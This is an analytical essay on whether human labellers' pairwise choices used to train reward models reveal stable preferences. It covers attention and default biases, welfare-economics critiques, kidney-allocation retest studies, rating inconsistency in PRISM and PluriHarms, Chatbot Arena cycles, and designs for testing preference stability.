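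Suppose B is better by 2 and there is no default. A labeller with an attention of 1 picks B 88% of the time. With an attention of 0.1, she picks B 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on her choices learns a gap of 0.2. It would learn the same gap from careful labellers if B were better by only 0.2. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A small score gap is most misleading when the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error.

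The number of labels a developer needs grows with the inverse square of attention, and no number is enough when attention is zero. Suppose the developer knows that one of two responses is better by 1, but not which, and wants to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. Under Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1, even if they know the attention and the default.

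Attention in Xing's broad sense seems to vary between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. A given difference affected the log odds six times as much for some participants as for others. The multiplier here also includes eyesight and effort, and judging angles is simpler than judging advice, so the result shows that the multiplier can vary but not how much it varies among labellers.

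### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, it only stretches or shrinks the scores. If attention varies between pairs, it can change the order of the scores. Xing gives an example with three responses, here called P, Q and R, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds |
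|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 1 | ε | ε |
| P over R | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| Q over R | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

We might imagine that Q and R have the same layout, so the difference between them is easy to see, while P is long and its advantages take effort to find. In every pair, most labellers choose the better response.

No set of scores fits these log odds. Scores fit exactly only if the log odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero, because each score is then added once and subtracted once. Going from P to Q, Q to R and R back to P, this cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε, or 5ε. A reward model still finds the closest scores it can. As the Borda count result implies, it matches each response's total wins, and for small log odds the probability of a win is about one half plus a quarter of the log odds. With R's score fixed at 0 and the three pairs equally common, matching the totals for P and Q gives

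$$(r_P - r_Q) + r_P = \varepsilon + \varepsilon$$

$$(r_Q - r_P) + r_Q = -\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon$$

The solution is $r_P = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $r_Q = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, so the reward model ranks Q above P.

The reversal also occurs with larger log odds. If ε is 0.4, labellers choose P over Q 60% of the time, P over R 60% of the time and Q over R 88% of the time. P's winning rates add up to 1.20 and Q's to 1.28. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for P and 1.11 for Q, which predict that P beats Q only 47% of the time. Q gets the higher score because its advantage over R is easier to see than P's.

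A developer would see almost the same choice rates here as in the earlier example of X, Y and Z. In that example, the labeller made no mistakes but the values changed with an unrecorded context, whereas here the values never change but the labeller misses some of the differences. Xing finds cycle sums larger than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, but notes that mixing different people and prompts could also cause them.

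### Why choices can't separate value, attention and default

One might hope that a better method could recover the true values from the same choices. Xing proves that none can without further assumptions. The proof takes one step. Pick any values for the responses and any amount of attention for each pair. Then set the default for each pair to

$$\eta = \ell - \beta\,\Delta$$

where ℓ is the observed log odds. Adding βΔ back gives ℓ, so the model reproduces every choice rate exactly, whatever values we picked. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind can't help, because all these explanations make the same predictions.

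Ruling out defaults helps only partly. Any set of values that ranks the majority's choice higher in each pair still fits the data, provided that attention for each pair is set to the log odds of that choice divided by the difference in value. So a lopsided vote may reflect a large difference in value or a small one that is easy to see.

The labeller's log odds are about 1.4 in favour of A over B when she is in a hurry and 1.4 in favour of B when she isn't. The table gives three explanations. Each cell lists the hurried figure first and the unhurried one second. A positive default favours A.

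| Explanation | Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs a short answer when hurried | 1.4, −1.4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She misses what B contains when hurried | −2.8, −2.8 | 0, 1 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Length impresses her when she has time | 1.4, 1.4 | 1, 1 | 0, −2.8 |

In the second row, for instance, she always leans towards short answers by 1.4. When she is in a hurry, nothing offsets this, so the log odds are 1.4. When she has time, she sees that B is better by 2.8, so the log odds are 1.4 − 2.8 = −1.4. All three rows give the same log odds, but they imply different rewards. The better response depends on the context under the first explanation, is always B under the second, and is always A under the third.

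A good fit doesn't rule out a default either. Suppose the true values are always 0.8 for the short answer A, 2.2 for the long answer B and 0 for C, and hurry adds 1.4 to A's appeal and subtracts 1.4 from B's. The hurried log odds are then exactly those of a labeller whose true values are 2.2, 0.8 and 0. Every cycle sum is zero, so the scores fit perfectly, but they combine the value of the responses with a habit of picking short ones. Xing gives a preference for concise answers as an example of a default that a Bradley-Terry model absorbs in this way.

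To choose between the three explanations, a developer needs assumptions or evidence from outside the choices, such as how long the labeller took to decide. But a developer who can't choose between the explanations can still train against the evasive response C, because none of them gives a reason to think that C is better than A or B.

### The inner rational agent

Even with better evidence, there may be no consistent preference to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the practice of treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those errors. They argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, economists describe in detail how the shell works, but assume the agent is rational and don't describe its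 psychology.

Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The workers knew the snacks and how hungry they would be at delivery, so the time at which they chose gave them no reason to want a different snack the following week. But that doesn't show that choosing either the healthy or the unhealthy snack was a mistake. In another experiment, students who had just received a mug put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Infante and colleagues accept that a twofold difference seems irrational, but point out that it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

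The behavioural economists Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. With full attention, the tenant would notice the exceptions in B, but she would still have to judge how many minutes of reading they are worth. If she answers differently at different times, a developer who calls one answer her true preference is making that judgment for her.

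Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, divides the critique into three claims and questions each: that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying those preferences. He supports using purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about using them to steer people's behaviour.

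The view also has a more modest defence that doesn't assume an inner agent. A developer can say that the labeller missed the second half of B without a theory of what a perfectly rational version of her would want. Infante and colleagues allow for cases like this. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, some customers fail to choose the cheapest, and it is fair to call that a mistake because the prices can be compared independently of what the customers think. A developer can check in much the same way whether a response misstates the law, but not whether it is too long, so this defence covers only some of the labeller's changes of choice.

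### Preferences and irrationality

Even if a person has stable preferences, her behaviour may not reveal them. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, points out that economists infer preferences from inconsistent choices by assuming a theory of how people decide, and that many theories usually fit the same choices. At the extreme, someone who always picks what she likes least behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what she likes best. Armstrong and Mindermann have similarly argued that AI systems that learn what people want by watching them can't separate preferences from irrationality without further assumptions.

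People who always choose the worst option are easy to rule out, but Bernheim also gives realistic examples, including one about impatience. Suppose a woman takes £100 today over £150 next year, but prefers £150 in two years to £100 in one. Her choices fit a rule that gives money today a weight of 1 and money in one or two years a weight of 0.6. Under this rule, £150 is worth £90 in either later year, which is less than £100 today but more than the £60 that £100 next year is worth.

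On one theory, she really values money equally in every year but exaggerates the importance of the present, so taking the £100 today is a mistake. On another, she really gives the second year a weight of 0.6 and the third a weight of 0.36, but anxiety about the distant future makes her treat the third year like the second. Taking the £100 today is then correct, and her mistake is choosing £150 in two years, which is really worth £54 to her, over £100 in one year, which is worth £60. On a third theory, she makes no mistake, and her choices are a compromise between a far-sighted part of her and a short-sighted one. All three theories predict the same choices, so no test based on choices can distinguish them.

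What a choice reveals can depend on what we decide to call a preference. Bernheim describes a model by Manzini and Mariotti in which a person first rules out whole categories of options and then chooses the best of the rest. A labeller might rule out anything longer than her screen and then pick the most accurate response left. We could call accuracy her preference and the first step a failure of attention, or we could say she wants short answers. Bernheim doubts that economists could determine which motives to count as preferences even with a full account of what happens in a person's brain.

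A defender can reply that all reasoning about other people relies on such assumptions. We assume that the American pedestrian doesn't want to be hit by a car, without requiring his behaviour to prove it. Bernheim accepts that readers may be comfortable ruling out the stranger theories, but he says that choices can't show which ones to rule out. He and Rangel therefore rely on choices alone. This avoids the need for a full theory of the person's mind, but it leaves A and B unranked unless there is specific evidence that the labeller misunderstood them.

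### Choices that depend on beliefs

A choice also depends on what the person believes will happen. Suppose the tenant's deposit was £1,000. Response B explains how she can claim it herself for a fee of £50, and response C recommends a lawyer, who charges £300 and succeeds 90% of the time. On average, C is worth £900 − £300, or £600. If the labeller thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding on her own, B seems worth £500 − £50, or £450, and she picks C. If her real chance is 80%, B is worth £800 − £50, or £750, which is more than C.

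Another labeller might know that the chance is 80% and pick C anyway, because she would pay more than £150 to avoid the paperwork. Both labellers' choices add the same triple to the dataset. C is better for the second labeller, but the first wants her money back at the lowest cost and is wrong about how to get it. A reward model that learns from the first labeller's choice will favour advice that leaves people like her £150 worse off on average.

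A labeller's beliefs can affect her choice before she has read anything. If most long answers she has seen were padded, she may reasonably expect the next one to be padded too. That expectation may be wrong about B even if it is right about long answers in general. Xing's model includes prior beliefs like this in the default, so they matter most when attention is low.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule would exclude the first labeller's choice of C, because she predicted its consequences wrongly. To apply the rule, the developer would need to know what she believed and how often such claims succeed. These are questions of fact, so in her case the developer can identify a mistake without deciding what she ought to want. The second labeller made no such error, and a developer who overruled her choice would have to claim to know better than she does how much avoiding the paperwork is worth.

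## Whether a labeller's changes of choice are random or follow the context

On the noise view, a labeller has one ranking and makes random errors, so she should change her choice most often when two responses are close in value, and a new context shouldn't shift her choices in any particular direction. On the context view, she has a separate ranking for each context, so she should mostly repeat her choices while the context stays the same and shift them in a consistent direction when it changes. Few studies test both predictions on the same people, and most of the evidence comes from judgements other than choices between two chatbot responses.

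### Asking the same question again

The most direct evidence about chatbot responses comes from the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer as before in 68% of them. Each comparison was between two answers to a question the participant had once asked ChatGPT, and only one answer drew on stored facts about the participant. People favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

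The noise view predicts this difference. If errors are independent, 73.9% agreement means labellers pick the response they rank higher about 85% of the time, and 58.6% agreement means they do so about 71% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gaps between the two responses would be about 1.7 and 0.9.

The sample is very small, though. Even if strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in six. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which didn't count as agreement, so some of the 24 changes may not be reversals. Some changes could also reflect a different mood or need, because the participants' circumstances varied even though the questions and answers stayed fixed.

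Two other studies repeated comparisons many more times, but the choices were between kidney patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

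On the three easy comparisons, people picked their own usual patient more than 99% of the time. On the three that divided the group, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. If someone picks her usual patient 86% of the time, two of her answers to the same comparison will match only 76% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

Accidental clicks probably explain few of these changes. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let people go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On each of the three contested comparisons, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. They may have taken longer because those decisions felt close.

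People seem to change their choices more often when they value the two options similarly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score the patients. On the contested comparisons, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). This result is slightly circular, because the answers to the repeated comparisons helped to determine the weights. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from the other comparisons, and found the same pattern.

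The study's 404 participants completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. The true rates may be higher, because 1,410 people began the study and the results exclude everyone who failed an attention check or completed fewer than three sessions.

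Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes are not just random noise, because they are related to how difficult people found the comparison. But the random-utility model predicts this relationship. The finding is evidence against errors that are equally likely on every comparison, such as labels flipped at a single rate $e$, but not against random error in general.

### Whether people changed their rule

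Evidence against a single ranking must show that the ranking itself changed. Both kidney studies tested for this by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions for other pairs of patients.

Two such models will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers don't determine a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues therefore invented a decision-maker that follows a fixed list of rules. In the larger experiment, it gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by who has more elderly dependants, and so on. They fitted models to its answers to the same questions. The table shows how often two models predicted the same choice.

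| Models compared | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One person in two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| The fixed rules in two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People were less consistent than the fixed rules, and they agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with each other. That six-point gap is probably an underestimate, because the comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions, while the comparison of a person with themselves used models based on one session each.

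Boerstler and colleagues take the lower agreement as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, the invented decision-maker never makes a mistake. Someone with constant priorities who makes random errors would also give somewhat different answers in each session, so the models trained on those answers would agree with each other less often than the models of the fixed rules. The comparison shows that people don't apply one rule perfectly, which people who hold the noise view already accept. A fairer test would give the invented decision-maker the same error rate as a person.

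Keswani and colleagues have better evidence that priorities change. In their data, models of the same person from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. If each person had one ranking and a constant error rate, the gap would not affect agreement. But the correlation is weak (−0.12) and pools data from different people, so those who left longer gaps may simply have been less consistent.

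They also tested how well a model trained on one session predicted the person's later choices. For the least consistent participants, the model's errors became more frequent over successive comparisons. This trend was clear for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, but not quite significant for the second. Changing priorities would produce this trend, but so would growing tiredness if it added random errors to later answers.

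To identify the kind of change, Keswani and colleagues divided the participants into four groups, using median splits on how often they repeated their answers and how similar their models stayed.

- The 147 people who were stable on both measures gradually relied on fewer features of the patients.
- The 49 who repeated their answers but whose models changed also came to rely on fewer features, though they started with more.
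- The 55 who changed their answers but whose models stayed similar kept using many features throughout.
- The 153 who were unstable on both measures used many features and kept changing how much weight they gave them.

The last description is partly true by construction, since these people are in the group because their models changed. The drift towards fewer features is more informative, but Keswani and colleagues see two possible causes, which would produce the same choices. If the participants grew tired and stopped considering everything, a developer should prefer their early choices. If they worked out what mattered to them, their later choices are better evidence.

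Interviews can sometimes reveal why people change their minds. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people reasoned aloud about similar kidney decisions, and four of them changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. Two reconsidered whether a patient's dependants should matter after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Calling such a change a random error would be odd, because the person can say what changed her mind. But the context hasn't changed in the ordinary sense either, unless being asked for a reason counts as a change of context.

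### Conflicting ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked with chatbots and rated the replies. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart on scales that go up to 100. The ratings conflicted in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

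These figures don't measure how often labellers contradict themselves, because similar prompts are not identical and nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. The researchers judged that one request was more harmful than the other in 392 of the 673 PluriHarms pairs, so a labeller should rate them differently.

The threshold also affects the result. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a labeller's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, however careful the labellers are.

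A labeller's ratings can change without changing her choice. Suppose she rates two responses 60 and 50 on Monday and 80 and 70 on Friday. Both ratings have risen by 20 points, but she would choose the same response on both days, so the shift would not appear in a dataset of pairwise choices.

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave clearly different ratings to the same reply from the same chatbot to the same prompt. They sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

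| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

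The table shows what large changes can look like, but not how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the table leaves out anyone who rated the same reply similarly both times. We therefore can't conclude that 57% of inconsistent labels, let alone of all labels, come from people with no preference.

The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. They assigned a case to "no real preference" when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about such content. Given this rule, it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were put in that category. The researchers acknowledge that the type of content influenced the classification, but regard the strong association between content type and category as a sign that the categories capture something real.

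Context might explain some of these cases too. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the chatbot, but not the earlier conversation. A person might see "You're welcome" once after a useful conversation and again after a frustrating one. If she used the scale to rate the conversation, she could reasonably give the same reply 100 and then 50.

### Different wording and different ratings of harm

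PluriHarms compared wordings using three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. A labeller's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One labeller gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

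The wording may have caused such differences, but we can't tell from the data. If these labellers had rated the same wording twice, their two ratings might have differed by more than 30 points nearly as often. To attribute the differences to the wording, we would need to know how often that happens, or see most labellers' ratings move in the same direction.

Whether two questions are equivalent is also a matter of judgement. In another pair, one question is how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting it, and the other is how a student of penetration testing would reverse-engineer one. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as the same question. A labeller might think it matters that only the first rules out exploitation, although the person who rated them 93 and 12 judged the first to be more harmful. In a small survey where the wording changed only slightly, about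 13% of labellers gave inconsistent ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the labellers in PluriHarms rated requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by an average of 13.2 points. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Leaving out the less consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and is therefore not ordinary noise.

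This difference between labellers matters to a developer who plans to discard the inconsistent ones, because the remaining labels would be stricter. But it doesn't show that any one labeller becomes more lenient when she changes her mind. Part of the difference may also come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything above 85 has no room to differ from herself by more than 15 points, while someone whose ratings are lower and more spread out has room to vary in both directions.

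### Changing the interface and the training

Experiments can test directly whether conditions affect choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The participants first learned that each move loses one point, each coin earns one point, and reaching the goal earns 50.

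There are two sensible ways to compare paths in this game. One is to count the points earned along the path, which the researchers call its partial return. The other is to count the points lost by departing from the best possible play, which they call its regret.

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. On path A, it makes three moves, collects a coin and ends up 11 moves from the goal, earning −2 points. On path B, it makes three moves straight towards the goal and earns −3. Path A earns more, but if the vehicle then drives directly to the goal, it will finish with 37 points after path A and 40 after path B. Path A therefore has a regret of 3 and path B has none.

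The researchers randomly assigned people to see each path's partial return, its regret, or neither. Those who saw one of these figures made choices more consistent with it than those who saw neither, even though nobody told them to use it. In a second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the figures and apply it. This had a similar effect, but each group had only ten people.

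The weaker interventions had mixed results. When people learned a method in one game and then compared paths in another, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one designed to suggest a particular method, worked only in some settings.

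Random error around one ranking doesn't explain these results, because the two figures shift people's choices in opposite directions on pairs like A and B. No participant saw the same paths under two conditions, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so some participants would have chosen differently in another group. We can't tell from the experiments which participants, or how many.

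The implications for chatbot responses are less clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fixed the value of every coin and move in advance, and influenced only how people turned those values into a preference. A labeller who judges whether an answer is too long has no agreed point values to work from. She may be easier to influence than someone in the grid game, or harder if she already has firm habits.

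### Reading and listening

Presenting responses as speech instead of text changes the conditions of a comparison but not the words. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot responses, and randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. After exclusions, there were 94 participants, and each response had about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech.

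For each prompt, the researchers checked whether readers and listeners gave the same response the higher average rating. The two groups agreed on 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

Some disagreement is inevitable with so few ratings. The researchers estimated the reliability of the average ratings at 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text. If speech made no difference, the speech and text averages would have the same winner for roughly 78% of prompts, assuming that they measure the gap between two responses as reliably as they measure each response. That figure would be lower if the two responses to a prompt were usually close in quality.

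Broukhim and colleagues found no overall shift in preferences between text and speech, but a model that let the effect of speech differ from prompt to prompt fitted the ratings significantly better than one that did not. This fits the view that labellers' changes of choice follow the context. The effect did not show up in the average because speech favoured one response on some prompts and the other response elsewhere.

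Some of the differences had a recognisable source. Both groups rated longer responses higher, though the effect was somewhat stronger among readers. Both groups also tended to rate the second response higher. This order effect favours one position, so it isn't random error in a labeller's choices.

As in the grid experiments, different people took part in each condition, so the 53% comes from comparing the average preferences of two groups. Individual labellers who heard the responses after reading them could change their choices more or less often than that.

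### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for a different sign that one ranking isn't enough, namely log odds that don't add up to zero around a loop of comparisons. The data were votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

The test finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the observed log odds. For each pair, it squares the difference between the observed log odds and the fitted score gap, then multiplies the result by the number of votes. The cyclic share is the sum of these values divided by the vote-weighted sum of the squared log odds. It is zero when the scores fit perfectly.

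In the earlier example of P, Q and R, with ε at 0.4, the log odds are 0.4 for P over Q, 2.0 for Q over R and 0.4 for P over R, so the cycle sum is 2.0. If the pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores leave a third of this sum, or 0.67, unexplained on each pair. The squares of these remainders add up to 1.33 and the squares of the log odds to 4.32, so the cyclic share is 31%. The cyclic share is less than 0.01% for the hurried tenant, whose choices one set of scores fits almost exactly.

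In the Arena votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cyclic share, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from chatbots with fixed scores, keeping the same number of votes for each pair. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and the probability of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.008, so no single set of scores for the chatbots explains the votes well.

The result is statistically clear but small, and it depends on how Xing treats ties. Visitors declared a tie in 31% of the comparisons. When Xing counted a tie as half a win for each chatbot, the probability rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once sparsely compared pairs were included. No individual loop stood out, so the evidence comes from many small discrepancies.

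Even a large excess could arise without any visitor contradicting herself. Suppose three visitors rank three chatbots in the orders that earlier produced a cycle across contexts: x, y, z for the first, y, z, x for the second and z, x, y for the third. Their pooled votes have a cycle sum of 2.08, even though each visitor would make the same choices if asked again.

The prompts also differ, so the votes on one pair of chatbots may come mostly from coding questions and those on another from requests for poems. A chatbot that is better at coding and worse at poetry can then be part of a cycle even if every visitor has the same tastes. Xing therefore regards the result as consistent with limited attention but not as specific evidence for it.

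Pooled votes can also hide inconsistency. In the tenant example, context strongly affects the choices, yet the pooled choices fit one set of scores exactly and contain no cycle. An even split doesn't reveal anything about individuals either. In one contested kidney comparison, the group chose one patient 52.9% of the time, but each person chose the patient she herself usually picked 86.4% of the time on average. To find out whether a labeller contradicts herself, a developer has to know which choices are hers and ask her at least some questions twice.

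### What random error and context can explain

In the kidney studies, people rarely change their choices on easy comparisons and often change them on close ones, which random error explains. The three-day retest also suggests random error, though less reliably. But context could produce the same pattern, since a slight shift in a person's mood or needs between sessions would reverse only her close choices.

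The experiments on the grid game and on speech fit the context view better, because the researchers set the conditions, assigned people to them at random, and found that choices depended on the condition. The preference for whichever response comes second is also systematic, but it gives a developer no reason to learn a separate ranking for each order. The wording comparisons in PluriHarms would support the context view if labellers were much more consistent when rating the same wording twice than when rating different wordings.

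Neither randomness nor context is enough to explain people who gradually drop features from their decisions, or who change their minds when they try to give a reason. Their rankings seem to change over time, although the researchers asked the same kind of question under much the same conditions. The person who rated a reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 presents a different problem. Her ratings may be random, but she may have no underlying preference for them to deviate from.

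The Arena cycles and the link between inconsistency and leniency could both arise from differences between people, so they don't help to show whether a labeller's changes of choice are random or follow the context. The only remaining evidence on repeated choices between two chatbot responses is the retest with ten participants. Its 68% agreement could come from labellers who err at random on every pair, or from labellers who choose reliably in each context and were in a different one three days later.

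## How to test whether a comparison reveals a stable preference

A labeller's preference between two responses is stable if it persists when she sees the pair again, in a different order, with the question reworded, or in another relevant context. Testing only one of these conditions is not enough, because each test detects only some of the ways a choice can fail to show what she prefers.

### Repetition after a delay

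The simplest test is to show the labeller the same pair some days later. This detects choices she makes more or less at random, but not a mistake she makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. The delay has to be long enough for the labeller to forget her first choice, but short enough that her needs haven't changed.

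We also learn little from a single repeat about why a labeller changed her choice. The 68% agreement in the three-day retest has at least two possible explanations. Labellers may have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time, or they may have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). More labels would reveal a ranking for every pair in the first case, but for only 36% of pairs in the second.

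Showing the same comparison a third time doesn't help distinguish the two accounts. When someone chooses three times between two responses, either all three choices match or exactly one pair of choices does. If all three match with probability $q$, the expected number of matching pairs is $3q + (1-q)$. Any two choices match with probability 0.68, so this number must equal 3 × 0.68, and $q$ is 0.52 on either account.

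With a fourth showing, the accounts make different predictions:

| Result of four showings | 20% errors on every pair | Firm on 36%, coin flips on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| 2 to 2 | 15.4% | 24.0% |

On the first account, there are six orders in which the labeller can pick her favourite exactly twice in four tries. Each has probability 0.8² × 0.2², so the chance of an even split is 15.4%. On the second account, only coin flips can split evenly. They make up 64% of cases and split evenly 37.5% of the time, so the chance is 24%.

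These are also the lowest and highest shares of even splits that any set of independent choices with 68% agreement can produce. Suppose she picks one response in a pair with probability $p$, and let $v = p(1-p)$. Her chance of agreeing with herself is $1-2v$, so $v$ must average 0.16 across pairs. Her chance of an even split is $6v^2$. The average of $v^2$ is smallest when $v$ is the same for every pair, and largest when $v$ is always at one of its extremes, 0 or ¼. A share between 15.4% and 24% would mean some preferences are firmer than others, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

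The developer can now work out how many pairs to test. Suppose she wants to reject the first account at the usual 5% level, and to succeed 80% of the time if the second account is true. The standard formula multiplies the spread of the results under each account by the corresponding number of standard errors, 1.96 and 0.84, and divides by the difference between the two shares:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.154 \times 0.846} + 0.84\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76}}{0.24-0.154}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

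The test therefore needs about 150 pairs and 600 choices, or about 100 pairs if the developer also uses the difference in 3–1 splits. The three-day retest showed each pair only twice, so it couldn't have distinguished between these accounts, no matter how many people took part.

The developer should keep the context fixed during this test, because a labeller with firm but opposite preferences in two contexts would also produce even splits. The result describes the set of pairs as a whole and doesn't identify which pairs reflect firm preferences. On the second account, the labeller chose at random on 18% of the pairs with four matching choices, and those choices matched by chance.

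### Order, wording and context

Swapping the order detects a labeller who saves effort by picking whichever response she sees first, and can also measure how strong that habit is. Suppose she picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log odds for A are 1.39 and 0. If the first position always adds the same amount and the second subtracts it, her preference for A is the average of these, 0.69, and the position effect is also 0.69. Without the order effect, she would pick A 67% of the time. Swapping doesn't detect habits that depend on the responses themselves, such as always picking the longer one.

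If an annotator reverses her choice once after the two responses swap places, that is weak evidence that order affects her choice, because she might have changed it anyway. The developer needs to compare how often she repeats her choice when the order stays the same with how often she repeats it when the order changes. Testing the effect of rewording requires the same baseline.

Rewording the question detects preferences that a person forms from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a treatment with a 90% survival rate, which people judge differently when they hear that 10% of patients die. The test works only if both wordings mean the same thing.

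*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a more demanding version from psychology, in which a person chooses between two options and also does a matching task, stating how good one option would have to be on some criterion to equal the other. A developer could ask the labeller to choose between A and B, and on another day ask how long B could get, with the same details, before it was no better than A. If she says 250 words and B has 400, she has ranked A above B. If she chose B directly, the two answers conflict. *Reasons and Means* treats such conflicts as a sign that people have no clear preference between some options. But people's answers to choice and matching questions differ systematically, so a labeller may answer each kind of question the same way every time and still contradict herself between them.

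The developer tests for the effect of context by changing the situation and keeping the responses fixed. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) test language models with a design that would also suit labellers. They present each of 1,000 questions in four versions: alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with related text that has no bearing on the answer. GPT-5.5 was right 96.0% of the time with no added text, 86.1% with the misleading hint and 96.1% with the irrelevant text. Since the irrelevant text did not lower accuracy, the drop came from the misleading hint and not from extra reading alone.

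A labeller could compare responses A and B with no further information, for a tenant with five minutes, for a tenant with a free afternoon, and for a tenant who lives on the second floor. If the floor changes her choice as often as the time available does, the changes are not evidence of separate rankings for different situations. If nothing changes her choice, she may have a stable preference, or she may not be reading the descriptions. The developer can include a pair where the situation clearly should matter to tell which.

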